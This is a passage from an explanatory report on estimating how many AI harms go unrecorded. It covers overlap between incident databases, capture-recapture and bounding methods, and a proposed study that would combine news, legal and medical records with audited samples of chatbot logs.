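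Researchers have already done much of the work needed for an estimate. *Whose Risks Count?* merged records into 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor. The missing number is how many of the 2,872 the OECD's monitor also recorded. The estimated total would be about 10,500 if it recorded 80% of them and about 33,500 if it recorded 20%. The paper's data and matching rules are available, so someone could probably work out the overlap.

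By contrast, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists 1,143 child-related incidents from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. These add up to its total of 1,331, so each incident must be counted under only one database, and the overlap between databases can't be calculated from the published counts.

Even if the overlap were known, any estimate from these databases would probably be too low, because *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* says the AIID and the OECD's monitor probably share many sources. The paper cites research on capture-recapture but treats recorded cases as a minimum rather than applying the method. The numbers are also too small for narrow questions. The paper's search for chatbots and self-harm in 2025 found six individual cases in the AIID and three in the OECD's monitor. If two cases appeared in both, the estimate would be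 9. If only one did, it would be 18, and with no overlap the formula gives no answer.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, so these records don't depend on journalists. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared them with 75 incidents from the AIID. They concluded that statistical models of incident data were inadequate for judging risk on their own and should inform a panel of experts instead. Few other AI harms have a mandatory register for comparison.

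Researchers can also bound the error in a finding without assuming that any lists are independent. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests such bounds for incident databases. Suppose that 60% of recorded incidents involve chatbots and that half of all incidents are unrecorded. The true share could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the unrecorded incidents involve chatbots, to 80%, if all of them do. The bounds are safe but often too wide to be useful, and researchers still have to estimate how many incidents are unrecorded.

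### A study that could work

A feasible study would start with one harm in one country over one or two years, such as injuries and deaths that a victim, relative or doctor attributes to a chatbot's advice. It would use three lists:

- news reports, with the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor merged into one list because they share sources;
- lawsuits and complaints to regulators;
- hospital and coroners' records, which would need a new question about chatbot use.

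Lawsuits attract reporters, so the news and legal lists would overlap too much. Researchers could use the medical list to help measure this, by checking whether the patients on it who sued were more likely to appear in the news than those who didn't. They could then adjust the estimate, but they would still have to assume that the pattern is the same for people who aren't on the medical list.

The study would need names, dates and places to match cases, so a health agency would probably have to do the matching and publish only the totals. Two people should match the records independently and report how the estimate changes if doubtful pairs count as the same case. They should also check a sample from each list for false entries. The margin of error from chance would be around 20% with about 100 shared cases and around 60% with ten, so a small country might have to combine several years of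 data.

AI companies could start sooner because they already have the logs. Reading 3,000 unflagged conversations in each of 20 languages would take about 3,000 hours, or three months' work for six reviewers. That would be enough to discover if a classifier was failing badly in Hausa, say, but not to measure very rare harms. Adding 200 planted cases per language would give a rough recall figure for each. An outside auditor should choose the samples and write the planted cases, since a company testing itself has a reason to make them easy.
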